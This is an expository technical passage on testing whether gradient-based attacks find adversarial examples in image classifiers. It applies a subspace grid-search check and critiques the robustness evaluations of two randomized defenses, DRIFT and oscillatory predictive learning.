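A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, too many to search exhaustively, but brute force is feasible in a slice with only a few dimensions. Lucas and colleagues pick between one and six perpendicular directions, lay a grid over the part of the slice within the perturbation budget, and classify every point. They also try the same number of random points and run PGD confined to the slice. If PGD doesn't find nearly all the adversarial examples that the grid finds, the gradients are misleading.

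They tried this with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 on an undefended network and on one that uses k-winners-take-all. For each method, the table gives the number of vulnerable images it found as a share of those found by at least one method.

| Search method | Undefended | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, 1 run | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 runs | 100% | 86% |
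| PGD, 20 runs | 100% | 91% |

Ten runs of PGD were enough for the undefended network, but 20 runs still missed some vulnerable images on the defended one. The gap between PGD and the grid search was widest in six dimensions, where 20 runs of PGD found 83 percent of the vulnerable images and the grid search found all of them.

The test checks only whether a gradient-based attack finds the adversarial examples in a six-dimensional slice. It does not measure how robust a model is, because the slice contains few of the adversarial examples that exist. The test also needs a deterministic model. A six-dimensional grid with nine values per axis has up to 531,441 points, and with 100 draws at each, one image would take 53 million network passes. For a randomized defense, it is more practical to run the test on the fixed-seed version.

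### Two recent defenses

The table compares the tests in two papers, *DRIFT* from September 2025 and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* from September 2026. The second proposes oscillatory predictive learning, which reached 76.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's random mode at 8/255 and 86.8 percent on clean images.

| Step | *DRIFT* | Oscillatory predictive learning |
|---|---|---|
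| Draws behind each final answer | One | Not stated |
| Gradients | Exact, and identity as a stand-in | Exact |
| Steps | 40 only | 10, 20, 50 and 100 |
| Samples per step | 5, 10 and 20, on one network | 5 for PGD, 20 for AutoAttack |
| Restarts | Not reported | 5 |
| Step size | One value | Not reported |
| Sign agreement between samples | Not reported | Not reported |
| Interval | None | Spread over five trained models |
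| Version without randomness | None | Trained separately |

### DRIFT

The main results of *DRIFT* use 5 samples per step, although accuracy was still falling at 20. On the transformer ViT-B/16 at 4/255, accuracy was 57.6 percent with 5 samples and 38.6 percent with 20. The paper did not repeat the sweep on the other three networks.

The paper also lists how often a perturbation made for one filter leaves each other filter correct. It leaves out the accuracy of the attacked filter itself. If the attack always fools that filter, the expected accuracy of a random choice among the four is easy to compute, and the best single-filter attack would beat the reported EOT attack on every network:

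| Network | EOT, 5 samples | Best attack on one filter, if it always fools that filter |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| DeiT-S | 48.2% | 41.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 56.7% | 53.9% |

The assumption may be too generous. On Inception-v3, though, the single-filter attack would still do better even if the model classified half of the images correctly with the filter the attack targeted.

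Two checks in the paper for obfuscated gradients are weaker than they look. One compares the computed slope with the measured slope along random directions of length 1, and finds a typical mismatch of 0.005 to 0.008. But the gradient has a median length of 1.67, and in 150,528 dimensions the slope along a random direction is typically only about 1/388 of that, or 0.004. The mismatch is at least as large as the slope, so a gradient of zero would have passed. Repeating the check along the gradient's direction would fix this.

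The other check is a plot of the loss around an image, which shows a smooth plane. The plot only covers points within 0.017 of the image in Euclidean distance, and almost any surface looks flat at that scale. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can move up to 6.1.

Sampling error is probably large too. Many of the percentages are multiples of 1/189 (84.66 percent is 160 out of 189), which suggests a test set of 189 images. The 95 percent confidence interval around a result of 50 percent would then be about 7 points either way.

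None of this breaks the defense. The strongest published result on ViT-B/16 leaves accuracy at 38.6 percent at 4/255 and 18.5 percent at 8/255, and nobody knows how much further it would fall under stronger attacks. Running the attacks suggested in earlier sections for more steps would largely settle this. They are worth trying because *DRIFT* resembles the models of Boytsov and colleagues. Both put small trained networks with skip connections in front of a frozen classifier and pick one at random. However, BPDA broke their models, while on *DRIFT* the identity stand-in worked less well than exact gradients.

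### Oscillatory predictive learning

The units in this defense are small rotating vectors that pull their neighbours into alignment over a few rounds of updates. The randomness comes from their starting positions. The network first trains without labels, by predicting one altered view of an image from another. The defense uses no adversarial training or purification.

Its testing was more thorough in some ways. Accuracy under PGD with 5 samples fell from 79.8 percent at 10 steps to 76.1 at 100, with only 0.4 points of the drop after step 50. The same AutoAttack protocol reduced the accuracy of a version with four-dimensional units to 0.03 percent, even though that version also had random starting positions, so random starts alone do not defeat the attack. A separately trained version without randomness scored 76.8 percent, which also suggests that the noise is not what protects the model.

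The headline figure is too high, because adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 left the model with 70.6 percent accuracy, 6 points lower than under AutoAttack with full access, which is the second warning sign. The paper cites the weaker performance of the Square attack, which left 81.8 percent accuracy, as evidence that the gradients are informative. This is weak evidence on the randomized model, because the model's random outputs make Square less effective.

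The comparison with other defenses is also unreliable, because the protocol overestimated one of them by about 25 points. The paper ranks the model above DiffPure, which has 71.3 percent robust accuracy under the same protocol, but later attacks reduced that figure to about 46 percent.

The appendix also reports two runs with identical listed settings but robust accuracies of 75.9 and 30.1 percent. The paper does not comment on the difference. Either an unlisted setting differed or the training is unstable.

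An easy next step would be to attack the version without randomness more thoroughly. According to the paper, all these runs used the same protocol, which means AutoPGD alone. The standard AutoAttack or a subspace search would be a fairer test, and random outputs would no longer hamper AutoAttack's Square component. An evaluator could then try the resulting images on the randomized model. Until someone does this, 70.6 percent is the best available upper bound on the randomized model's robust accuracy.
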